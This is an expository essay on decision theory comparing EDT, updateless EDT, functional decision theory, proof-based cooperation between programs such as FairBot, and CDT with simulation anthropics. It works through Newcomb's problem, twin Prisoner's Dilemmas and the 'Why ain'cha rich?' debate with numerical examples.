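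Finnveden mostly considers agents that observe nothing correlated with each other's choices except their own choices and the effects of those choices. For such agents, any other evidence preserves d on average. This evidence can also come from further thought. Alice might know everything she will ever know about both programs and still be unsure what conditional credences those facts support. Learning what she would conclude after more thought could then work like learning which program Bob runs, though Finnveden warns that this involves logical or even philosophical uncertainty, where the usual rules of probability may not apply.

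### Which influence to investigate

Finnveden argues that before paying, Alice should investigate whether somebody else's influence is real, rather than her own. He returns to the circle of Alice, Bob and Carol, who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice believes that she influences Bob, Bob influences Carol, and Carol influences Alice, each with a d of 0.5.

He adds three independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false. The value of d between Alice's choice and Bob's is 1 if fact *a* is true and 0 if it is false. Facts *b* and *c* determine Bob's influence on Carol and Carol's influence on Alice in the same way. Anyone can pay $0.10 to learn any of these facts, and each agent commits in advance to a plan for what to do with the answer. The table shows what three plans are worth to Alice, compared with doing nothing.

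| Alice's plan | Expected cost | Expected increase in what Bob sends her | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Learn *a*, pay Carol only if it is true | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Learn *c*, pay Carol only if it is true | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

In the second plan, Alice keeps her dollar whenever she has no influence on Bob. But if Bob follows the corresponding plan, he pays her only when he has influence on Carol. Alice therefore gains only if *a* and *b* are both true, which happens a quarter of the time.

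In the third plan, Alice pays Carol only if Carol really influences her. Bob's corresponding plan is to pay Alice only if she really influences him (fact *a*). When *a* is true, he follows her plan, finds that *a* is true and pays. When *a* is false, her choice makes no difference to what he does, so she loses nothing if he refuses to pay. By the same reasoning, Bob wants to learn *a* and Carol wants to learn *b*.

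Finnveden calls the conclusion "quite wild" and says he still finds it puzzling. It would not hold if Alice updated Carol's credences on Alice's own decision. Carol's act could then no longer be evidence about that decision, so Carol's influence would always be 0 and nobody in the circle would have a reason to pay.

The result is less strange when two agents have the same beliefs about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and one fact determines whether d is 0.5 or 0.1 for both of them. Each should pay only if d is above 1/3. If both think the two values are equally likely, paying without checking is worth −$0.10 to each of them, while checking and paying only if d is 0.5 is worth $0.25 before the cost of the check. Both will therefore pay $0.10 to learn which value d has.

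If Alice thought there was only a 10% chance that d was 0.5, checking would be worth just $0.05 to her, even if she and Bob agreed about everything else. If checking cost $0.10, Bob would want to check and she wouldn't. Finnveden thinks their decisions about checking would then probably not correspond, so Bob could no longer count on Alice to do as he did.

### What an EDT agent would build

An EDT agent that expects its correlations to change may want to control its later actions. Finnveden asks what kind of successor such an agent would design, whether a new program or a modified version of itself.

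In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play the $1-for-$10 gift game. One program always keeps the dollar. The other is updateless. It calculates the expected values of giving and keeping from its maker's prior credences, conditional on its own act, and does whichever is better. Alice thinks that Bob is 50% likely to choose the updateless program and that two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike. But she thinks her choice of program is no evidence about which one Bob chooses or what his program does.

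If Alice deploys the updateless program, it will give, because it calculates that giving is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and keeping is worth about $0. Alice agrees that the two updateless programs are correlated. But she expects $5 from Bob's program on average whichever program she deploys, and the one that keeps the dollar saves her $1, so under EDT she should deploy that one.

Alice's decision depends on the correlation between her own act, choosing a program, and what Bob's side does. If choosing a program that gives raised her credence that Bob's program gives by 0.6, that choice would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = $5 more than the alternative, and she would make it. Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent wants its successor to benefit those the agent itself was correlated with when it made the choice, not those the successor is correlated with later. The successor should also keep gathering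 evidence about who could influence its maker, and change whom it helps accordingly.

An updateless program, by contrast, takes its own correlations into account, using its maker's prior to evaluate them. Finnveden limits his conclusion to cases where the two sides can't observe each other. If Alice and Bob could each see which program the other had deployed, the updateless program would do much better than the one that always keeps the dollar.

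### Keeping a correlation by not updating

An updateless agent gains from correlations that an ordinary EDT agent loses when it learns more. Finnveden mentions agents that might agree to share the benefits of power before they know which of them will have it. Suppose either Alice or Bob will come to power, and whoever does can pay $1 to give the other $10. Alice thinks she has a 50% chance of coming to power, and planning to give raises by 0.5 her credence that Bob also plans to give. The plan is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $2 to her.

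Once Alice learns that she has the power, Bob has nothing to give her. Her choice may still be evidence about what he would have done, but that no longer affects what she gets, so an ordinary EDT agent keeps the dollar. An updateless agent still pays, because paying is part of the plan that looked best before it learned that it had the power.

This doesn't free the agent from its credences. If q is Alice's prior credence that she will have the power, the plan is worth:

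(1 − q) × d × 10 − q.

With q at 0.5, the policy of paying is worth following if d is above 0.1, the same threshold as in the ordinary gift game. An agent with a prior d of 0.5 pays, and one with a prior d of 0.05 keeps the dollar. Both may now know the same things about who has power and what each can do with it, and differ only in their credence about how Bob would have acted if he had come to power. Since he never will, nothing that happens later can show which of them was right. An agent with a d of 0.5 would also keep the dollar if it had started out more than 5/6 confident that it would be in power.

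Updateless agents can still respond to evidence, because their plans can include instructions such as "give only if a report shows that Bob's program resembles mine." But the prior determines which reports should matter and how much, and if the prior is wrong about this, the agent won't correct it later as an ordinary EDT agent would.

### What could justify the prior

An updateless agent also needs to know which credences count as its prior. If Alice took hers from the moment after she learned that she had the power, q would be 1 and she would keep the dollar. Under Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, as Isaacs and Levinstein summarize it, an agent should do roughly what it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the beginning of its life, before anyone had made predictions about it. This settles which moment the prior comes from, but a newborn has no views about predictors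 or distant copies, so the theorist has to say what credences it should have had.

Consistency won't determine an agent's credences. Skyrms discusses the condition that an agent's current credence in a claim, on the supposition that its later credence will be x, should also be x. Someone can offer an agent that violates this condition a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. But an agent with a prior d of 0.5 and one with a prior d of 0.05 can both satisfy the condition.

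An updateless agent might instead defend its prior as the one that any rational agent would have before seeing evidence. Harsanyi's view that the same information should lead to the same opinions lends some support to this defense. If there is a uniquely rational prior, two updateless agents that used it would agree about d, and their agreement would not depend on their histories. But the prior would have to include conditional credences about how similar programs behave, and nobody has a general method for settling these. Even logical inductors can disagree about acts that no program ever performs.

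EDT itself offers a more limited defence. An agent that expects to learn something inconvenient can judge by its present credences that it would do better to fix a plan now. Finnveden argues, though, that the plan it has reason to fix is based on the correlations it has now. If Alice already knows that she has the power, adopting the updateless plan costs her a dollar and, by her present estimate, gains her nothing. She might accept that she would have wanted to commit earlier, but she would need some further reason to act on credences she no longer holds.

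## Theories that look for the dependence outside the agent's credences

An updateless agent keeps its correlations by not updating, but those correlations still come from its prior. Other proposals are attempts to find a link between two agents' choices that doesn't come from credences. In functional decision theory (FDT), the proposed link is in the computations that produce the choices.

### Fixing the output of a procedure

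Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain this dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both add 6288 and 1048 and show 7336. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display can be nearly sure of the other, because both depend on what the sum is. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way. Had one been green, the other would still be pink.

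Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the displays subjunctive dependence. An agent and its exact copy are linked in the same way, since both choices are outputs of the same function. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent computes that output in advance.

FDT's decision rule is adapted from a version of CDT based on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In that version the agent has a probability distribution P and a graph G, whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the node for its action to that act, recalculates everything downstream and leaves the rest unchanged. FDT applies the same steps to a different node, which represents the output of the agent's decision procedure. Arrows run from this node to the agent's own act and to anything else that runs or models the procedure.

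FDT value of act A = expected value given do(output of my procedure = A).

Here "do" marks an intervention that sets the output to A, as opposed to learning that the output is A. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, setting the output to one-boxing gives the opaque box a 0.99 chance of being full, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Setting it to two-boxing gives the box a 0.01 chance of being full, so two-boxing is worth $11,000. In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow runs from the output to the lesion, so the chance of cancer is the same for both acts and the agent smokes.

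The arrows are not always easy to draw. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends CDT, recommends studying a lesion that affects the smoker's decision rule instead of the desire to smoke. Such a lesion helps determine which function the smoker runs, but it doesn't run or model that function. The paper concludes that FDT should recommend smoking here too, because what other people with the same rule decide makes no difference to the smoker.

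### The graph is part of what the agent believes

FDT does avoid depending on one credence, the agent's credence about what it will do, because the agent sets its output instead of conditioning on it. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with EDT, which can't evaluate an act with a probability of zero if it uses the ratio formula. They conclude that an EDT agent's choices depend on its prior.

But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that P and G both describe the agent's model of its situation, and they compare the theories only for agents whose models are accurate. An agent that is unsure of the graph can weigh the possible graphs by its credences, just as a CDT agent weighs causal hypotheses.

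Suppose an FDT agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a credence of g that the other player runs the same procedure, and a credence of 1 − g that the other player is unrelated and equally likely to cooperate or defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 3g + 1.5(1 − g) and defecting is worth g + 3(1 − g), so the agent cooperates if g is above 3/7 (about 0.43). An EDT agent with these beliefs would calculate the same two values. If g is 0.2 and the other player is in fact an exact copy, both defect and get 1 each, even though their choices depend on a single function.

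Finding the right graph is also hard. Pearl worked out how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has worked out how to infer subjunctive dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Although an experimenter can assign acts at random, they can't make a function return a different output for the same input.

Having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function does not avoid the problem, because the predictor has modelled the function the agent really uses. To keep the prediction in line with the choice, the agent would have to imagine that the predictor's model had changed as well, which is the supposition it was trying to avoid.

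### Near-copies that take different shortcuts

A real program can't evaluate every possibility, so it can only approximate FDT, for example by sampling a few scenarios or using rules of thumb. Two programs will probably use different approximations, and *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that this is enough to stop them cooperating. Different approximations are different functions, so each has its own node in the graph. Arrows run from the ideal theory to both approximations, but not between them. When an agent sets the output of its own approximation, the other player's choice stays the same, so the agent defects.

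Conditional credences can still support cooperation. Suppose each approximation gives the ideal theory's answer 95% of the time, with independent errors, and the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the ideal answer is to cooperate. If its own approximation outputs cooperation, that credence rises to 0.95, and its credence that the other player cooperates is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. If its approximation outputs defection, its credence that the other player cooperates is 0.095. The expected payoff is about 2.7 for cooperating and about 1.4 for defecting. At these payoffs, the agent would cooperate as long as each approximation was right more than about 83% of the time.

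An FDT agent could assign some credence to both players using exactly the same approximation. But under the earlier example's assumptions about other players, this credence would have to be above 0.43, which would be hard to justify because there are so many ways to approximate a theory.

A defender of FDT could reply that simple games don't require shortcuts. Two programs might both work out the ideal answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they approximate elsewhere. The post responds that the programs would then have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place. That requirement seems too strict, because it follows only if one node stands for everything a program would do in every situation. If a node stood for the output in this game alone, two programs that handled the game the same way could share it.

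The agent might also reason that both approximations come from the ideal theory, and choose as if it were setting the *ideal* output. Setting that output would affect the other player's choice. But *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* concedes that it is unclear whether the agent would have any such influence or would only be pretending to.

In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares rejects the idea that "you" refers to a single physical instance of your algorithm. This makes it less strange that an agent can determine what its exact copy does, but leaves open what to say about a program that runs a slightly different algorithm.

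Differences between programs can weaken conditional credences too. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that two agents who share a theory may not share a whole decision procedure, because they may model the problem differently or pay attention to different evidence. An EDT agent can lower d gradually to reflect such differences, while in this argument FDT's dependence disappears as soon as the functions differ.

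### Supposing a different output

Even with exact copies, FDT relies on logical counterfactuals. If the agent's function outputs one-boxing, it does so by mathematical necessity, so supposing otherwise means supposing something impossible. A counterpossible is a statement about what would be true if something impossible were the case. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* counts the need for a theory of counterpossibles among the main challenges for FDT.

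Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains what could go wrong if FDT supposed falsehoods the way mathematicians often do. They suppose something false in order to refute it, and accept whatever they can derive from it. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On this way of supposing, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and also contain a million.

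The agent's probabilities also become inconsistent, because while it supposes the false output, it presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the function does not have that output. Schwarz also asks what happens to the function's outputs in other problems. If they change as well, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

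Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to work out how somebody's prediction would change if the agent's output were different.

The comparison with mathematicians helps FDT less than it may seem to, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. Their reasoning may amount to conditional credences under logical uncertainty, which EDT already uses. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope to define FDT by conditioning on the output. That version would need a way to condition on false mathematical claims, and its dependence would lie in the agent's credences.

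Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose something possible instead, for example that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. But the agent would then need a separate reason to think that its copy was the same kind of agent.

He also describes a case that shows how much FDT's advice can depend on beliefs about other people. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed.

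Suppose he values a life without children at 100, a life with them at 20 and never existing at 0. Let f be his credence that his father followed FDT, and suppose that if his father did not, he would exist whatever he chose. FDT assigns having no children a value of 100(1 − f), so it recommends having them if f is above 0.8. If he thinks his father acted on impulse, FDT recommends not having them.

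### Which algorithm a machine is running

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) denies that there is a fact about which systems run the agent's procedure. The objections so far have allowed that there is such a fact, whether or not the agent knows it. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator gives the negative of our answers and so runs a different algorithm, but if the sign means the opposite there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

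In MacAskill's view, the calculators are just two physical processes, and which algorithm each runs depends on how people interpret its outputs. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation. FDT recommends one box if the simulation is interpreted as running the agent's algorithm, and two boxes if it isn't.

Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. FDT would probably treat the link between origin and choice as a statistical correlation and take both boxes. Demski suggested in a comment on a draft that FDT's defenders could accept this result. MacAskill replies that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

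He also objects that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a statistical regularity. Suppose some physical condition makes people likely to take one box and also causes the money to be in that box. FDT recommends two-boxing. If an agent instead looks at the condition and then puts the money in the box, FDT may recommend one-boxing. Somewhere between a simple mechanism and a sophisticated observer, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

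Defenders can answer that every theory based on expected value has such points, since a tiny change can make one act slightly better than another. CDT's advice can also flip after a small change in a coin that determines which of two causal structures is in place. On the calculators, defenders can reply that anyone who thinks pain consists in running certain computations already needs there to be facts about which computations a system runs, so FDT would be no worse off than that theory of mind.

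MacAskill's argument is also weaker for exact copies than for calculators with different displays. Two physically identical machines with the same inputs run the same algorithm as long as both are interpreted the same way. The disagreement matters more for predictors and near-copies, where someone has to decide which differences count.

Another defence treats logical counterfactuals as subjective, as a Bayesian treats the prior. The agent then doesn't have to discover a fact about what would happen if its function had another output. This answers the objection that there may be no such fact, but it gives up the idea that FDT's dependence exists apart from the agent's beliefs.

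### Cooperation by proof

Two programs that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate. The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls it IsMeBot. Two IsMeBots cooperate, and neither player would do better by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. But if one player adds a comment to the code, both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs.

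*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead of exact matches. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each can prove that the other cooperates, even though this looks circular because each cooperates only if it finds such a proof. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both searches succeed. The theorem is that, for any claim P, a formal proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

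*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why FairBot cooperates with its copy. Let P be the claim that it does. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this conditional from FairBot's code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, so each program finds the proof and cooperates.

The reason is easier to see with a sentence L built to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then FairBot cooperates with its copy."

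1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable.
2. From L and the fact that L is provable, the system can prove that FairBot cooperates.
3. FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.
4. So if L is provable, FairBot cooperates. But this is L itself, and steps 1 to 3 have just proved it.
5. L is therefore provable, and FairBot cooperates.

No step uses a credence, and neither program estimates d or checks how similar the other is. If the system proves only true claims, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player who replaced one FairBot with such a program would get 1 instead of 3. This version of FairBot has unlimited time to search, but Critch proves a form of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources.

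### Choosing which program to run

The decision to run FairBot still depends on the player's credences. Suppose a player is choosing between FairBot and a program that always defects. The player has credence x that the other side will submit FairBot, credence y that it will submit a program that always cooperates, and the remaining credence that it will submit one that always defects. Compared with the defecting program, FairBot gets 2 more against another FairBot, 2 less against the program that always cooperates, and the same against the one that always defects. FairBot is therefore the better choice only if x is greater than y. The player also has to trust that the code on display is the code that will run.

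CDT can recommend submitting FairBot because the other program reads the submitted code and reacts to it, so the choice of program causes the other's response. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses this point to argue that AI systems wouldn't need a non-causal theory to cooperate by reading each other's code. A CDT agent that could only choose between plain cooperation and plain defection would still defect. An agent that submitted FairBot would also switch to defecting if it could change its program after the other side had read it, so the submission has to be binding.

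### Prediction instead of resemblance

Two agents' choices can be correlated because the agents think alike, or because one predicts the other and cooperates only with agents it expects to cooperate. Proofs about source code are an extreme case of this kind of prediction. The predicting agent may have quite different values and methods, provided it understands the other.

Under EDT, the two sources can add to d. Suppose Alice is 40% confident that Bob gives only to people he expects to give, and she thinks he predicts her correctly 90% of the time whichever act she chooses. If he is that sort of agent, her probability that he gives is 0.9 if she gives and 0.1 if she doesn't, a difference of 0.8. If he isn't, she thinks her choice is no evidence about his. So d is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, well above the gift game's threshold of 0.1. Alice needs credences about Bob's policy and skill, but the two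 of them need not resemble each other.

Prediction helps less if Bob knows little about Alice, for example only that she is one of 1,000 people who fit a certain description. If he accurately predicts the group's average behaviour, one more person giving raises that average by 0.001. Alice's choice matters more to his prediction if it is also evidence about what the others in the group will do, which again depends on resemblance.

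Under CDT, Alice can't count a prediction Bob has already made as something she affects, unless Bob made it by simulating her and she might be the simulation.

### CDT for an agent that may be a simulation

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs a simulation of the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. With a credence of 0.5 in each, the expected value of one-boxing under CDT is $499,500 higher than that of two-boxing.

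In general, if the agent has credence s that it is the simulation, CDT recommends taking one box when s × 1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × 1,000, which means s has to be above 1/1,001. This is almost the same threshold as for the credence that the boxes were rigged. The calculation also assumes that the simulation cares about the money the real agent will get.

An FDT agent supposes that its output settles both the prediction and the real choice, whereas an agent who reasons that it might be the simulation causes only one of them and is unsure which. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), which criticises FDT, reports that many of FDT's defenders also appeal to the possibility of being the simulation.

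The right value of s can be controversial. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box with probability one half. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes only that box. The predictor is then 75% accurate. There is one copy of the agent after heads and two after tails, so the problem resembles Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and has to say how likely each result is.

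One answer, called halfing, keeps the credence in tails at 1/2 and divides it between the two copies, so s is 1/4. Thirding gives each of the three possible copies the same credence, so s is 1/3. With $1,000 in the transparent box, CDT recommends taking one box either way. With $400,000 in it, the answers differ:

| | Credence in being the simulation | Gain from one-boxing if simulated | Loss from one-boxing if real | Expected advantage of one-boxing |
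|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | −$50,000 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | about $66,667 |

An agent choosing a policy before the coin toss would prefer one-boxing, which is worth $750,000 compared with $650,000 for two-boxing. Thirding therefore leads CDT to the policy that looked best in advance, while halfing doesn't.

Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to agents that contain no literal simulation. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she believes that Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with this probability if, for each choice, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Her two choices would take six simulations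 in total, so under thirding Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is one of them.

Her high credence comes from the formula, which describes how she believes her twin Theodora's policy varies with her own. She has turned that belief into a belief about where she is. If she had thought that Theodora cooperated half the time regardless of what she herself did, she would have had no reason to think she was in a simulation, and defecting would have been the rational choice under CDT.

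The conversion isn't always possible. Cooper and colleagues require the other agent's policy to vary continuously with the agent's own. If that policy jumps, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation make CDT compatible with the best policy. The agent also needs a reason to adopt such beliefs. If a predictor relies on a personality test from two days ago, the agent may well doubt that anything in the test could be itself, and then CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

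## Whether a procedure works by its results or by the agent's own lights

A CDT agent that doubts it is a simulation takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. Whether this means that its procedure doesn't work depends on what "work" means.

By the standard of Bayesian decision theory, a choice succeeds if it is the best one according to credences that fit the agent's evidence. Ahmed compares a decision theory to a machine that takes in what an agent thinks and wants and puts out a recommendation. He claims that EDT gives rational advice given those inputs, not that the inputs are right. By the other standard, a way of choosing succeeds if people who choose that way end up better off than those who don't, on average over many cases, since a single good result could be luck.

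Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, writes the average result of an act A as:

average value of A = sum over all outcomes O of (share of cases of A that led to O) × U(O).

This is the EDT formula with actual frequencies in place of conditional credences. If an agent's conditional credences match those frequencies, the act that EDT recommends also has the best average result. Otherwise, the two standards can conflict.

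### Two agents that misjudge the predictor

Suppose two agents follow EDT in Newcomb's problem. The sceptical agent thinks the predictor is right 50% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses. It expects to get $500,000 on average by taking one box and $501,000 by taking both, so it takes both. The trusting agent thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time. It expects $990,000 on average from one box and $11,000 from both, so it takes one. The table shows what each agent gets on average, depending on how accurate the predictor really is.

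| | Predictor is right 99% of the time | Predictor is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical agent (takes both boxes) | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Trusting agent (takes one box) | $990,000 | $500,000 |

If the predictor is accurate, the sceptical agent does far worse than people who take one box, because it doesn't believe in the correlation and so doesn't act on it. Whether it also fails by the Bayesian standard depends on its evidence. If nobody told it about the predictor's record, 50% may have been a reasonable estimate, in which case it chose well despite the poor result. If it had seen the predictor get 990 out of 1,000 choices right, its credence didn't fit its evidence, and EDT calculated correctly from the wrong figure.

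If the predictor is only guessing, the trusting agent expects $990,000 from taking only the opaque box but averages $500,000. Half of the opaque boxes are full whatever the agent believes or chooses, so it would have averaged $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

The sceptical agent's mistake costs $979,000 on average and the trusting agent's costs $1,000, so an agent that is unsure about the predictor should lean towards taking one box. If it has a credence of only 0.01 that the predictor is 99% accurate, and 0.99 that the predictor is guessing, its credence that the prediction is correct is 0.5049, still above Lewis's threshold of 0.5005.

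Defenders of EDT and CDT agree that the trusting agent would have done better to take both boxes, but they disagree about the sceptical agent. A defender of EDT will say that taking both boxes was a very expensive choice. A defender of CDT will say that it gained the agent $1,000, because the opaque box was almost certainly already empty.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

CDT agents that know the predictor's accuracy also take both boxes and average $11,000. One-boxers sometimes taunt them by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart, a question Lewis took up in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981).

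Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, there was no million for them to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the choice doesn't cause the reward.

He then asked whether one-boxers had to accept that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich. To test this, he imagined that the predictor changes sides and announces a new policy: the million will now go only to people who are about to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. There are three possibilities:

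- EDT counts taking one box as irrational. Taking one box is then a sign that the million is there, so EDT recommends it.
- EDT counts taking both boxes as irrational. Taking both is then a sign that the million is there, so EDT recommends that.
- EDT counts the two acts as equally good. The predictor then never leaves a million, so taking both is better by $1,000.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so the predictor can't carry out the policy while the agent believes the announcement. Lewis concluded that irrationality by EDT's standard can be richly rewarded only "by surprise". The sceptical agent is an example. Taking one box would have been irrational by its credences, and it didn't expect the predictor to reward people who took one box, but the predictor did. CDT agents that know the predictor's record do expect the reward. Lewis admitted that two-boxers could not claim to be surprised,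 and he called the dispute a standoff.

*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes an argument that Ahmed and Price (2011) base on this foresight in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. They argue that everyone can see that one-boxers get more on average, so taking one box is foreseeably better and CDT recommends the foreseeably worse option. In their view, it is rational to follow a strategy if everyone knows that it does better on average.

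### A bet on which CDT does better

Arntzenius, who also takes both boxes, answered the taunt with a case in which EDT agents end up poorer. Mary bets repeatedly on games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, knowing that the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win it.

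| | If told "you will win" | If told "you will lose" | Share of bets that win | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | 90% | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 | 10% | −$0.70 |

Under EDT, Mary bets on the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or lose her bet, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She loses an average of 70 cents per game. A CDT agent that relies on its 0.9 credence that the Yankees will win bets on them every time and gains an average of 70 cents per game.

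Ahmed and Price object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, reports that a book by Ahmed gives a similar answer, that an outcome is foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence it has when it chooses. Mary's evidence includes the announcement. People who bet on the Red Sox do better both among those who have heard that they will win and among those who have heard that they will lose. People who bet on the Yankees do better overall only because they more often hear that they will win.

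Two-boxers make the same kind of comparison when they divide people by whether the opaque box is full. But Mary has heard the announcement, while an agent in Newcomb's problem hasn't seen inside the box. This gives Ahmed and Price a reason to divide people by what they have heard but not by what is in their boxes.

They also argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe that they can affect the past. The CDT side of the example has a difficulty too, because Arntzenius assumes that the CDT agent has no credences about which bet it will make. If it knew that it would bet on the Yankees, it would infer from "you will lose" that the Red Sox were going to win, and CDT would then recommend betting on the Red Sox.

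### Which people to compare

Schwarz argues that comparisons of wealth matter only between people who face the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Nobody would take the CDT supporters' better meals as evidence for CDT.

But people disagree about what makes two choices the same. The table shows who does better under three ways of grouping choices. It includes a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor still rewards people who leave the $1,000 after seeing the $1 million.

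| What the people share | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Baseball bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general description of the problem | One-boxers | One-boxers | Yankees bettors |
| What they know when they choose | One-boxers | Two-boxers | Red Sox bettors |
| The relevant facts they can't control | Two-boxers | Two-boxers | Yankees bettors |

The middle row is Ahmed's grouping and agrees with EDT throughout. The bottom row is Schwarz's grouping, which fixes the contents of the boxes or the result of each game, and it agrees with CDT. FDT's supporters count the two situations with transparent boxes as relevantly the same, whatever the agent sees, so agents who follow FDT come out richest in that problem. Schwarz concedes that he can't justify his grouping without assuming his own view of rational choice, but he thinks the same is true of the others.

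A fairness condition has the same problem. Both sides could agree that a comparison is fair only if the people differ only in what they choose and what their choices make a difference to. If making a difference means causing something, comparing one-boxers with two-boxers is unfair, because their opaque boxes have different contents and their choices didn't cause that difference. If it means being evidence of something, the contents of the box are among the things the choice makes a difference to, and the comparison is fair. So the condition can't show which theory is right, because anyone who applies it has already sided with one of them.

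### Equal opportunities

Wells says in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that wealth can still be a sign of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. He illustrates unequal opportunities with a problem in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and others take both, the one-boxers will be richer, though each of them has given up $1,000. Wells says that in Newcomb's problem too, if the predictor looks for a brain feature that one-boxers tend to have, their wealth comes from that feature and not from choosing well.

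One-boxers can point out that people know their eye colour before they choose, so EDT also recommends both boxes in the eye-colour problem, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the choice may be the agent's best evidence about its own brain.

To make opportunities equal, Wells lets a fair coin decide what everyone gets. A box holds a cheque for $6,000 after heads and a bill for $4,000 after tails. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which seems pointless. But a predictor has also foreseen whether the agent will pay for the box, and has set a light by the following rules:

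- If the box holds the cheque and the agent is going to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and the agent is going to pay for it, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides.

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look. Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and the agent pays for the box, the box must hold the cheque, since the light would be off if the box held the bill. If the agent takes the box for free, the chance of the cheque is only 2/3. The table shows the values under EDT.

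| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

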